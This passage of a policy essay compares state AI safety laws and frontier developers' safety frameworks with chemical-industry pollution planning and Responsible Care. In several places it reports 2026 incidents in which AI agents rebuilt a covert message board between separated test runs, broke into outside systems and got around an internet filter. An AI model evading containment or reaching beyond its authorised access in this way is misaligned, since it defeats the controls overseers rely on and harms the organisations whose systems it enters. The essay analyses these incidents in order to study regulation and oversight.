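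The usual reply is that AI varies over time rather than across many facilities. This fits the theory in *Management-Based Regulation*, which counts changing technology as a form of variety. Within a single company, the models, their uses and the methods of training and testing can all change from month to month. Brookings asks whether regulators can keep up with models that "evolve on monthly cycles". A condition a regulator wrote for a chatbot might be useless six months later for an agent that works unsupervised for days.

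The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 show how quickly a specific control can fail. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents had set up a message board to communicate between test runs that were meant to be separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service they were using and wiped the board, but within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built another. If a regulator had ordered OpenAI to close off that one service, the order would have been out of date almost at once.

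But OpenAI's own staff also had trouble keeping up. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Fast change is therefore a problem for the company's plan as well as for government rules. Whoever can notice a change and respond to it soonest is best placed to deal with it. That will often be the developer, but an outside expert with access to the same logs might have asked about the traffic earlier.

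Rough arithmetic suggests that variety over time does not fully substitute for variety across firms. If a regulator wrote separate conditions for each of 25,000 chemical facilities and revised them every ten years, it would have to write 2,500 sets a year. If it did the same for eight AI developers and revised the conditions every month, it would write 96 a year. Each set would be harder to write, and a late one might be worthless, so the regulator would need excellent staff, but not an impossible number of them.

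The regulator could also reduce the work by attaching conditions to the company rather than to each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes how this could cover every model the company develops, including those it uses only internally, as well as its research practices and its whole approach to safety. Those practices and that approach probably change more slowly than the models. For example, a rule about who may disable a monitoring system could last through several generations of models.

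The variety condition holds for frontier AI, though less strongly than it did for chemical plants. Rapid change is a good argument against a detailed statute that takes years to amend, but a much weaker one against a regulator that knows each company well and can revise the conditions it sets.

### Supervising each developer separately

Governments already regulate some industries this way. Each American nuclear reactor has its own licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at the plants. Banking may be the closer comparison, because a bank can take on new risks quickly and without building anything. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Staffing eight AI developers the same way would take 120 to 160 people. At $500,000 per person, the total would be at most $80 million a year,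 or $10 million per developer, which the government could recover through fees.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes how supervision might work. The law would forbid a company from certain activities, such as training a model above a computing threshold, unless it submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start by receiving regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might do little more than pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

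To deal with rapid change, Wills would give supervisors discretion over when to use these powers, so they could respond to a new danger without waiting for a new law. However, developers may not know in advance what will satisfy a supervisor, and supervisors could make arbitrary decisions.

*Certified Safe* would go further and require approval for each frontier model. It argues that this is practical in a small industry because an agency with few applications at once needs fewer experts and can decide faster. The workload could plausibly be that small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, each doing only one or two a year. At that rate, eight companies would submit at most 16 applications a year. The forecast of 81 models by the end of 2028 implies an average of about 21 a year, with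 more in the later years. An agency could probably handle either number, but not if it also had to approve every model update or every new tool that let a model act on its own.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposes a middle course. The law would begin with a broad principle, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and regulators would add specific rules as they learned which ones worked. In the meantime, regulators would oversee frontier developers closely, and some regulators might have permanent desks in the developers' offices. Other AI companies would be exempt from this level of oversight.

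Developers would still need to do their own planning under all of these proposals. The Federal Reserve mostly examines how well a bank identifies and manages its own risks, and looks into particular risks in depth when it has doubts. An AI supervisor would also have to start by examining the developer's own risk management, since no official could design a developer's whole safety programme. Supervision is better understood as a much stricter planning mandate, in which someone with authority reads the plan, questions the people who wrote it and can demand a better one. The state laws require a plan but don't give any official that authority.

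The record of supervision is mixed. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervisors often use their powers effectively, even when few people hold them to account. But Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 while under Federal Reserve supervision, and the 2008 financial crisis showed that supervisors who study one bank at a time can miss dangers that arise between banks. Permanent access isn't enough by itself either, since some meat inspectors had it and still could not judge a plant's HACCP plan.

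Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, firm-specific supervision is more feasible for them than it was for chemical plants, but there is little evidence yet on how well it would work. Bank supervisors have agreed measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against its loans, but nobody has an equivalent for how dangerous an AI model is.

### Comparison, cost and capture

Even if the state never moves to full supervision, having few firms also changes how an ordinary planning mandate works, most obviously by allowing each plan more attention. New York's new oversight office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, according to the governor's announcement, republished by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. A research centre at Binghamton University, launched with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office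 review developers' frameworks. If the centre spent all of that money on eight developers, it would have nearly $7 million for each. Divided among 25,000 chemical facilities, the same sum would be $2,200 each, which might pay for a short visit. The centre has other work, so it will spend less than $7 million per developer, but the difference would still be large.

Outsiders can compare the plans as well. One person can read eight published safety frameworks in a week or two, whereas no journalist could read thousands of pollution plans, which in Massachusetts were confidential anyway. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, already has an independent panel grade the companies, most recently in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). If seven developers explain how they protect their model weights and the eighth is vague, readers will notice. Comparison works less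 well if all eight plans are weak in the same place, because the best of them will still look good.

Developers can learn from one another too. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed its break-ins, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI's disclosure apparently prompted the search, which also showed that two of the leading developers had a similar weakness. Companies that copy each other's frameworks may also copy the gaps in them.

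The cost of planning should matter much less to frontier AI developers than it did to the small gas utilities that lacked engineers. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on writing and maintaining its safety framework. That would be 2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, 0.05% for one with revenue of $20 billion, and 1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Brookings reports that some observers worry companies will stay just below the law's thresholds to avoid its duties. On these figures, it would be odd for a company to give up a more capable model to avoid the cost of planning. A developer might still resist the measures in its plan, which can cost far more than the plan itself.

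Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is probably a greater danger when there are few companies. Wills lists it among the main drawbacks of supervision and thinks it is most acute where companies can pay far more than the government. A chemical plant inspector who wants to leave public service has thousands of possible employers, but the best-paid jobs for an expert in frontier AI safety may all be at the eight companies he or she supervises. A small group of companies can also agree on a lobbying position more easily than thousands can.

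Bank regulators try to limit capture by rotating supervisors between banks and making them wait before they take a job at a bank they supervised. They also examine the same issue at several banks at once, which makes leniency towards one of them easier to spot. Rotation would help less in AI, where every new posting would be at another potential employer. Comparing developers on a single issue looks more promising. Publication also helps because outsiders can check a published framework, whereas officials can soften a privately negotiated condition without anyone noticing. Moving from the current state laws to confidential supervision would give up some of that protection.

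### When one failure matters more than the average

A pollution mandate can work well even if it fails at many plants. Bennear's result is an average, so one plant that ignored its plan would barely have changed it. But among eight AI developers, one careless company could account for most of the risk.

In a hypothetical industry of eight developers, seven each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the eighth has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 2.7%. If a planning mandate halved the risk at the seven careful developers and did nothing at the eighth, developers would cut their own risks by an average of 44%, but the overall chance would fall only to about 2.3%. Halving the risk at the eighth developer alone would lower the overall chance to about 1.7%.

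A few large plants can produce most of an industry's pollution, and one AI developer could similarly account for most of the risk. Unlike with pollution, though, nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to tell which developer that is. A mandate may also affect that developer least, if it is careless because its managers don't take the risk seriously. This is a good reason to let regulators treat developers differently, but the three state laws impose the same duties on every large developer.

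*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that regulators will probably need a "macroprudential" approach, a term from banking for monitoring the whole system as well as each institution. For AI, this could mean asking whether several developers rely on the same testing company, or whether the theft of one developer's weights would make the others' precautions pointless.

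### Too few firms to measure an effect

A handful of developers is easier to supervise than thousands of facilities, but with so few it is much harder to tell statistically whether a law has worked. Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers average 0.5 serious incidents a year each, or four a year in total, and that a planning mandate reduces the rate by 30%. Researchers compare the number of incidents in equal periods before and after the law. They want an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

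If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate in each period, the expected number of incidents needed in the earlier period is about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.7) / (1 − 0.7)² ≈ 148*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.7 is the rate after the law divided by the rate before it. At four incidents a year, 148 incidents would take 37 years. The researchers would need 37 years of data from before the law, which would mean going back to 1989 for SB 53 given when it took effect, and another 37 years of data from after it.

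Larger effects are easier to detect:

| Fall in the incident rate | Expected incidents needed before the law | Years needed before the law, and again after it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 148 | 37 |
| 50% | 47 | 12 |
| 80% | 15 | 4 |

The last row is approximate because the formula is less accurate for small numbers. At the same incident rate, 5,000 plants would produce 2,500 incidents a year, and researchers would have 148 in about three weeks.

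The problem is worse than the table shows, because more agents and fuller reporting could raise the incident count even as developers became safer. Incidents also cluster, as they did in 2026, so the totals vary more than the formula accounts for.

Researchers also lack a good comparison group, whereas Bennear could use the states without a mandate. SB 53 applies to all the large developers at once, and a company is unlikely to run one safety programme for California and another for Texas. The later start dates in New York and Illinois don't help much, because those laws cover largely the same companies. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write frameworks, but there are few of them and they differ from the large ones in too many other ways.

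Researchers could get more data by counting frequent events within each company, such as staff requests for access to model weights or attempts by agents to reach a blocked website. Eight developers could produce thousands of these events in a month. Researchers could use the counts to tell whether a particular control had improved, but they would still have to argue that the control makes a catastrophe less likely.

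With so few developers, investigators could also study every serious incident in depth, as they do after plane crashes. They could ask whether the developer's framework had identified the danger, whether staff took the steps it required and whether those steps would have prevented the incident. In OpenAI's case, they might ask what the framework required when engineers first saw the unauthorised traffic in May. The answers could show whether the framework influenced what people did, though not the law's average effect.

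## Whether safety planning pays for the firm that does it

Pollution planning seems to have worked partly because it helped firms find cheaper ways to run their plants. AI developers will probably find some savings too. But some of the most important measures for protecting against a catastrophe, such as delaying a release, can cost a developer far more than they return.

### How a plant finds savings

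Compulsory planning in Massachusetts began as a compromise between industry and environmental groups, who chose it over bans on particular chemicals, according to the state's *TUR Planning and TUR Planners* (2021).

The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *TURA Planning Guidance* (2024) explains how a plant draws up its plan. For example, a factory that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent tells its employees every second year that a plan is due and asks them for ideas. Engineers diagram the solvent's path through each production line, from delivery to waste drum, and mark where some of it escapes. They also calculate how much solvent the line uses and loses per unit of product, so that a drop in output doesn't look like an improvement.

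The team then works out the full cost of using the solvent. Besides buying it, the factory pays to store it, dispose of the waste, insure against accidents, protect workers and file environmental reports. Firms often treat these additional costs as general overheads, so the manager of the cleaning line may never have seen them.

Next, the team lists ways to use less solvent, from fixing leaks to redesigning the product. It is expected to consult suppliers and technical literature as well as brainstorm. The team drops any option that is illegal, unworkable or likely to create a worse hazard, and estimates the costs and savings of the rest. If an option passes the firm's usual investment test, such as paying for itself within a set time, the firm must record it as economically feasible. The firm can still reject the option, but it has to explain why.

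*Program assessment at the 20 year mark* (Massey, 2011) gives examples of what plants found. At one, workers who handled a caustic solution in 30-gallon drums suggested a bulk tank. The tank replaced at least 2,500 drums a year and saved $70,000 annually in raw materials. Another plant bought presses that cut fibreglass in tighter patterns, which reduced its scrap by about a ton a week. Managers could have made changes like these without a law, but nothing had made them look for such improvements.

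Some plans are much less thorough. *TUR Plan Requirements*, a set of training slides from the state's Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), lists plans with missing options and missing technical analysis. It also notes that planners overuse a rule that lets them stop evaluating an option once it is clearly infeasible.

### Do the savings cover the cost?

Many economists would expect a plant to find few savings, because standard theory assumes that firms have already cut their costs as far as they can. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, reject this picture of competition as static and argue that well-designed environmental standards can prompt innovations that offset the cost of complying. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) traces similar arguments back to the 1800s but credits Porter with bringing them into mainstream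 debate.

The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that the offsets are real but tiny. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they compared $102 billion of American spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion, which means firms got back less than two cents for each dollar they spent.

Massachusetts appears to have done much better. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (Currier and Van Atten, 1997) estimates that the act cost $76.6 million between 1990 and 1997, including fees and new equipment, and saved firms $88.2 million in operating costs. The act covered about 600 firms, so the estimated net gain was roughly $19,000 per firm over eight years, excluding any health benefits. The two results are compatible because much of the national spending probably went to measures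 that firms had to take, whereas Massachusetts firms could pick the ones that paid.

The Massachusetts estimate has weaknesses, though. TURI, which the act created, paid for the study, and the savings come from a survey of the firms themselves. A bigger problem is that nearly half of the estimated savings (about $37 million of $80 million, before discounting) came in 1990–93, while the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 11* gave firms until July 1994 to finish their first plans. Some firms may have started planning early, but others may have made changes because of the act's separate reporting duty, so the study can't show that planning paid for itself.

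There is better evidence that the projects plants choose reduce pollution. In *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, Ranson, Cox and colleagues studied 334,000 source reduction projects at 21,550 US facilities. Releases of the targeted chemicals fell by 16% relative to other chemicals at the same facility, and by 9% relative to the same chemical at other facilities in the industry. The effect lasted at least five years. The 16% figure may be too high, because a plant that replaces one listed chemical with another will release more of the substitute, which is in the comparison group.

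The study examines how projects affected releases, so it can't show whether a law prompted the projects or whether they saved money. But Bennear found that plants required to plan were more likely to practise source reduction. Together, the two studies make it plausible that planning led to projects and that the projects cut releases.

Ranson and colleagues also found that easy projects achieved the least. Changing raw materials cut releases of the targeted chemical by about 20%, better operating practices cut them by about 5%, and tighter inventory control had no detectable effect. Plants used the easier methods more often, even though those methods tended to do less for the public. In Massey's survey, 63% of plants had improved operations and maintenance, 46% had substituted a material, and 28% had redesigned a production unit.

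### A measure the firm will take and one it won't

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. It leaves out the cost of planning and any public benefit from measure A.

| | Cost to the firm | Saving to the firm | Harm spared to the public | Net gain to the firm | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measure A** | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Measure B** | 3 | 1 | 10 | −2 | 8 |

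A firm that has to plan will discover A and adopt it. It will not adopt B, which does more good overall but loses the firm money. A more careful plan would only show that loss more clearly. The Massachusetts investment test would let the firm reject B for this reason.

B becomes worthwhile to the firm if enough of the public's harm comes back to it through lawsuits, lost customers or stricter regulation. Let *c* be the cost of a measure, *s* the firm's saving, *h* the harm it spares the public, and *k* the share of that harm the firm would otherwise expect to pay for. A firm that cares only about money will adopt the measure if

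*s + k × h > c*

For B, this means 1 + 10*k* > 3, so *k* has to be above 20%. Planning can help managers notice a *k* they had overlooked, since firms in Massachusetts have to consider possible liability and lost goodwill in their plans. But planning can't make a firm pay for harm it would otherwise escape paying for. This is especially a problem for catastrophes, since a company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 10% of it.

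Another jurisdiction's rules can also change what is profitable for a firm. Several plants in Massey's survey cut their use of lead to meet European Union restrictions on hazardous substances. One maker of audio and video equipment used its Massachusetts plan to organise the work, but did the work because of the European rules.

Some firms accept higher costs. An article on Trellis, a business news site, describes Massachusetts companies that saved money by reducing toxics and others that chose changes that cost them more. Managers may accept the extra cost because they care about their workers or expect gains that an accountant can't measure. The model therefore describes only what firms tend to do.

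### Which AI measures pay

Few AI measures are likely to resemble A, mainly because safety can limit what a developer sells. A chemical seller complained in Massey's survey that reducing toxics meant reducing its business. A frontier developer has a similar problem, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both a company's security team and a criminal. If the developer restricts that ability, it loses some legitimate customers. Researchers also work more slowly when containment keeps their agents off the internet.

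Delaying a model's release is probably the most expensive safety measure for a developer. If a new model would bring in $50 million a week, a six-month delay would cost $1.3 billion in revenue, and more if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. The delay might save the public far more than that, but the developer would get little of the benefit.

Some safety measures do appear to benefit the developer that adopts them. Customers want an agent that does what they ask and doesn't delete their files, so some work on controlling models also improves the product. A developer that prevents a serious incident also avoids the lawsuits and investigations that would follow. Banks and hospitals may pay more for a model they trust.

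Protecting model weights from theft is partly like A and partly like B. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the public $5 billion. Basic access controls cost $5 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 3%, which saves the developer an expected $70 million. Stronger controls cost another $50 million a year and reduce the chance from 3% to 1%. This saves the public an expected $100 million but the developer only $20 million, so the developer has good reason to buy only the basic controls.

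Planning could reveal more measures like the basic controls. Engineers could map every route an agent can take to the outside world, much as a plant maps the path of a solvent. With a thorough map, OpenAI might have understood the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

But the state AI laws leave out much of the process that uncovered savings in Massachusetts. None of the ten topics in SB 53 requires a developer to list the measures it considered, estimate what each would cost and save, or explain why it rejected any of them. A developer can describe its existing safeguards accurately without looking for better ones. Legislators could add these steps, although estimating the savings from preventing a catastrophe would be much harder for a developer than pricing a drum of solvent is for a plant.

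### What moved the firms in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps in 2026 that lost them time or sales. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The two-week pause affected training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic had found similar break-ins by its own models. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks.

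OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in training had got around an internet filter, and that the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

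On either account, something had gone wrong before OpenAI paused. The same was true in August, and the break-in led OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic paused its environments even though, as Semafor reported, it had in February dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Incidents therefore seem to explain the pauses better than written plans do.

Planning may have mattered more in two other decisions. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). When it released the model in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities. The framework gave OpenAI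 a threshold to act on, but the company had also just dealt with a break-in by its own agents, which may have influenced both decisions.

The other decision was to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Internal tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the strongest evidence for planning, because OpenAI gave up a release over a test result rather than waiting for the model to cause harm. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

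The effect of outside pressure is hard to separate from that of other causes. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in. That was too late to have caused the August pauses, though OpenAI may have expected an inquiry. According to Axios, the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the industry before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the companies may not have known. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it faced both investigations and had just had another incident. Fines under SB 53 were probably too small to matter much.

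These events are evidence against the view that competition always stops a developer from slowing down. However, the August pauses lasted only weeks, so they don't show that a developer would wait six months while a rival released its model. The incidents probably also made safety look more profitable by showing managers what a failure would cost them, which a good plan might have done earlier.

### When the cheap measures run out

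In Massachusetts, planning became less productive as plants repeated it. In Massey's survey, 70% of respondents always or usually found new options in their first round of planning, and 36% did in their second. In later rounds, 4% usually did and another 23% sometimes did. The share of firms reporting financial savings fell from 67% in a 1997 evaluation to 41% in Massey's survey, and 55% now named cost as a barrier. These numbers are rough, because only about a third of the plants answered Massey's survey and many respondents could not remember earlier years well. Still, they are what we would expect if plants adopted the cheapest measures first. Currier and Van Atten's estimates also fit this explanation, since yearly spending on equipment rose from $1 million in 1991 to a projected $7.2 million in 1997 while yearly savings barely changed.

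Researchers disagree about how long pollution prevention projects keep reducing releases. In a summary in EPA's *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, Khanna, Deltas and colleagues report that pollution prevention reduced releases the following year but had little or no effect after that. Ranson and colleagues found effects that lasted at least five years. Their result is probably more reliable because they used a larger sample and closer comparisons. If they are right, old projects keep working, and the gains from planning fade mainly because plants find fewer new ones. Khanna and colleagues also found diminishing returns, and they expect voluntary prevention to decline without some regulatory stimulus.

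New technology can give firms more cheap measures to take. Some Massachusetts plants that couldn't switch to water-based cleaning in the mid-1990s later cut their solvent use with sealed degreasing machines, which reached the market late in the decade. AI changes faster than metal cleaning, and each new model or tool brings new mistakes that are cheap to fix, so AI developers may keep finding savings for longer than the plants did.

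After a developer has tightened its access rules and closed the obvious routes to the internet, it still has to decide whether to take more expensive measures, such as delaying a dangerous model or selling it to fewer people. More capable models could do more harm to the public, but they would also bring in more revenue, so delaying them would cost more. Developers' reports of early savings from planning under SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence that they will accept a long delay when their plans call for one.

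## Turning voluntary safety frameworks into law

Most of the large AI developers had promised to write safety frameworks before any law required them to. The chemical industry made a similar promise in 1989, and researchers have since measured its effects. The promise seems not to have reduced pollution, though it may have prevented some accidents.

### What the chemical industry promised

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so careful firms shared the blame for careless ones. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry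 Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join.

Responsible Care was, in effect, a planning mandate without legal force. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. The codes specified what a company had to do but not what results it had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required ongoing reductions in waste but set no minimum amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

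It also had almost no enforcement. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, also lets firms set their own goals and doesn't limit how much they may pollute. To be certified, a firm sets up a system for choosing environmental goals, working towards them and checking progress, and an outside auditor examines that system.

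### Members polluted no less

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size and line of business. Firms that joined Responsible Care started out dirtier than average and, in the main comparison, improved more slowly than firms outside it. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant when the researchers looked only at changes within each firm, but that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

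Toxicity-weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so a member could have advertised a large, real reduction even if Responsible Care had contributed nothing to it.

King and Lenox think some firms used the programme as a smoke screen. Because membership made firms look alike, a poor performer could join, gain some protection from critics and make less effort than before. They also mention a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their releases more cautiously at the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

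Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so comparisons of members with non-members are hard to interpret. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Suppose Dow Chemical comes under pressure over a plant in New Jersey and joins partly for that reason. Its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant prompted the decision. If the pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership, plants like the one in Louisiana show the effect of membership. The method fails if the company cleans up both plants at once for other reasons, and the researchers ran statistical tests for this kind of problem.

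*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of the working paper, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year overall, so membership would have cancelled three or four years of progress. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the working paper, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found an increase in only some of its models. Neither version found that members polluted less on average.

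### Why accidents may be different

The same two economists found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

That estimate is probably too high. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by the economists Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reports that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The benefit appears only after adjusting for the kinds of firm that joined. That adjustment implies that members would otherwise have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the rate at other plants. The result is significant only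 at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A comparison of members' plants with similar plants outside the programme found a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Given members' actual rate, that is a fall of about 30%, which is easier to believe.

The same programme, in the same industry and years, might have reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute this difference to what each improvement costs the firm and what the firm gains from it. An accident brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and workers have an interest in avoiding one. Firms can prevent many accidents cheaply by getting senior managers to focus on safety. Under Responsible Care, chief executives signed their firms' safety reports and faced questions from other chief executives at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment,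 and several of the chemicals in the data were unregulated, so a firm gained little by releasing less of them.

This fits Coglianese and Lazer's model. It also suggests that AI developers are more likely to keep a promise to contain their agents, which protects them from lawsuits, than a promise to delay a profitable model.

### What outside certification changed

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002. By then, laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of a later article. Companies saw little left to gain from membership. The overhauled programme required each member to adopt a formal management system and hire an accredited outside firm to audit it. Audits began in 2005, and members had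 until the end of 2007 to complete their first.

Two studies found no detectable effect from third-party audits, even though audits ought to catch companies that sign up and change nothing. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the accident study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to dismiss. One likely reason is that auditors checked whether a company had a management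 system, and a company can run a sound system with unambitious goals.

Studies of ISO 14001 are more encouraging. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. They suggest that better management systems benefit the firm and also address the causes of many violations. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, also reports that members pollute less on average. But Vidovic and colleagues review one study that found a weak negative effect on emissions improvement, and warn that some of the early favourable studies relied on certified firms' answers to questionnaires.

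The finding on compliance may not carry over to AI. Environmental law already limited what those facilities could release, and a better management system helped them stay within the limits. AI developers face few such outside limits, so a good management system would mostly help them meet targets they had set themselves.

### From Seoul to published frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Another six had made the promise but published nothing, and nobody could penalise them for it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

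Some important developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. Those two did join a separate Chinese pledge in December 2024, along with 15 other companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pledge's signatories agreed to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

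A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from a framework by Campos and colleagues, which draws on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a company got 0% if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and up to 100% for an exemplary one. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

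The table shows selected results. The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
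| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best of each | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Many of the low scores come from vague wording. Most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a promise. Almost none described how they would look for kinds of danger not yet identified.

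Governance has the largest gap between the median and the best existing practice, which is a little surprising because other industries have already worked out how to do it. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Both problems would be easier to fix than the science of predicting what a new model can do.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a score of 18% does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risk. The researchers scored what companies wrote, which could be better or worse than what the companies did. They also scored whether a framework contained a commitment, so a company could do well with a threshold that was much too high. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The ranking also depends on what is counted. AI Lab Watch, another assessment, gives Google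 DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also covers things like safety research.

### What a law adds

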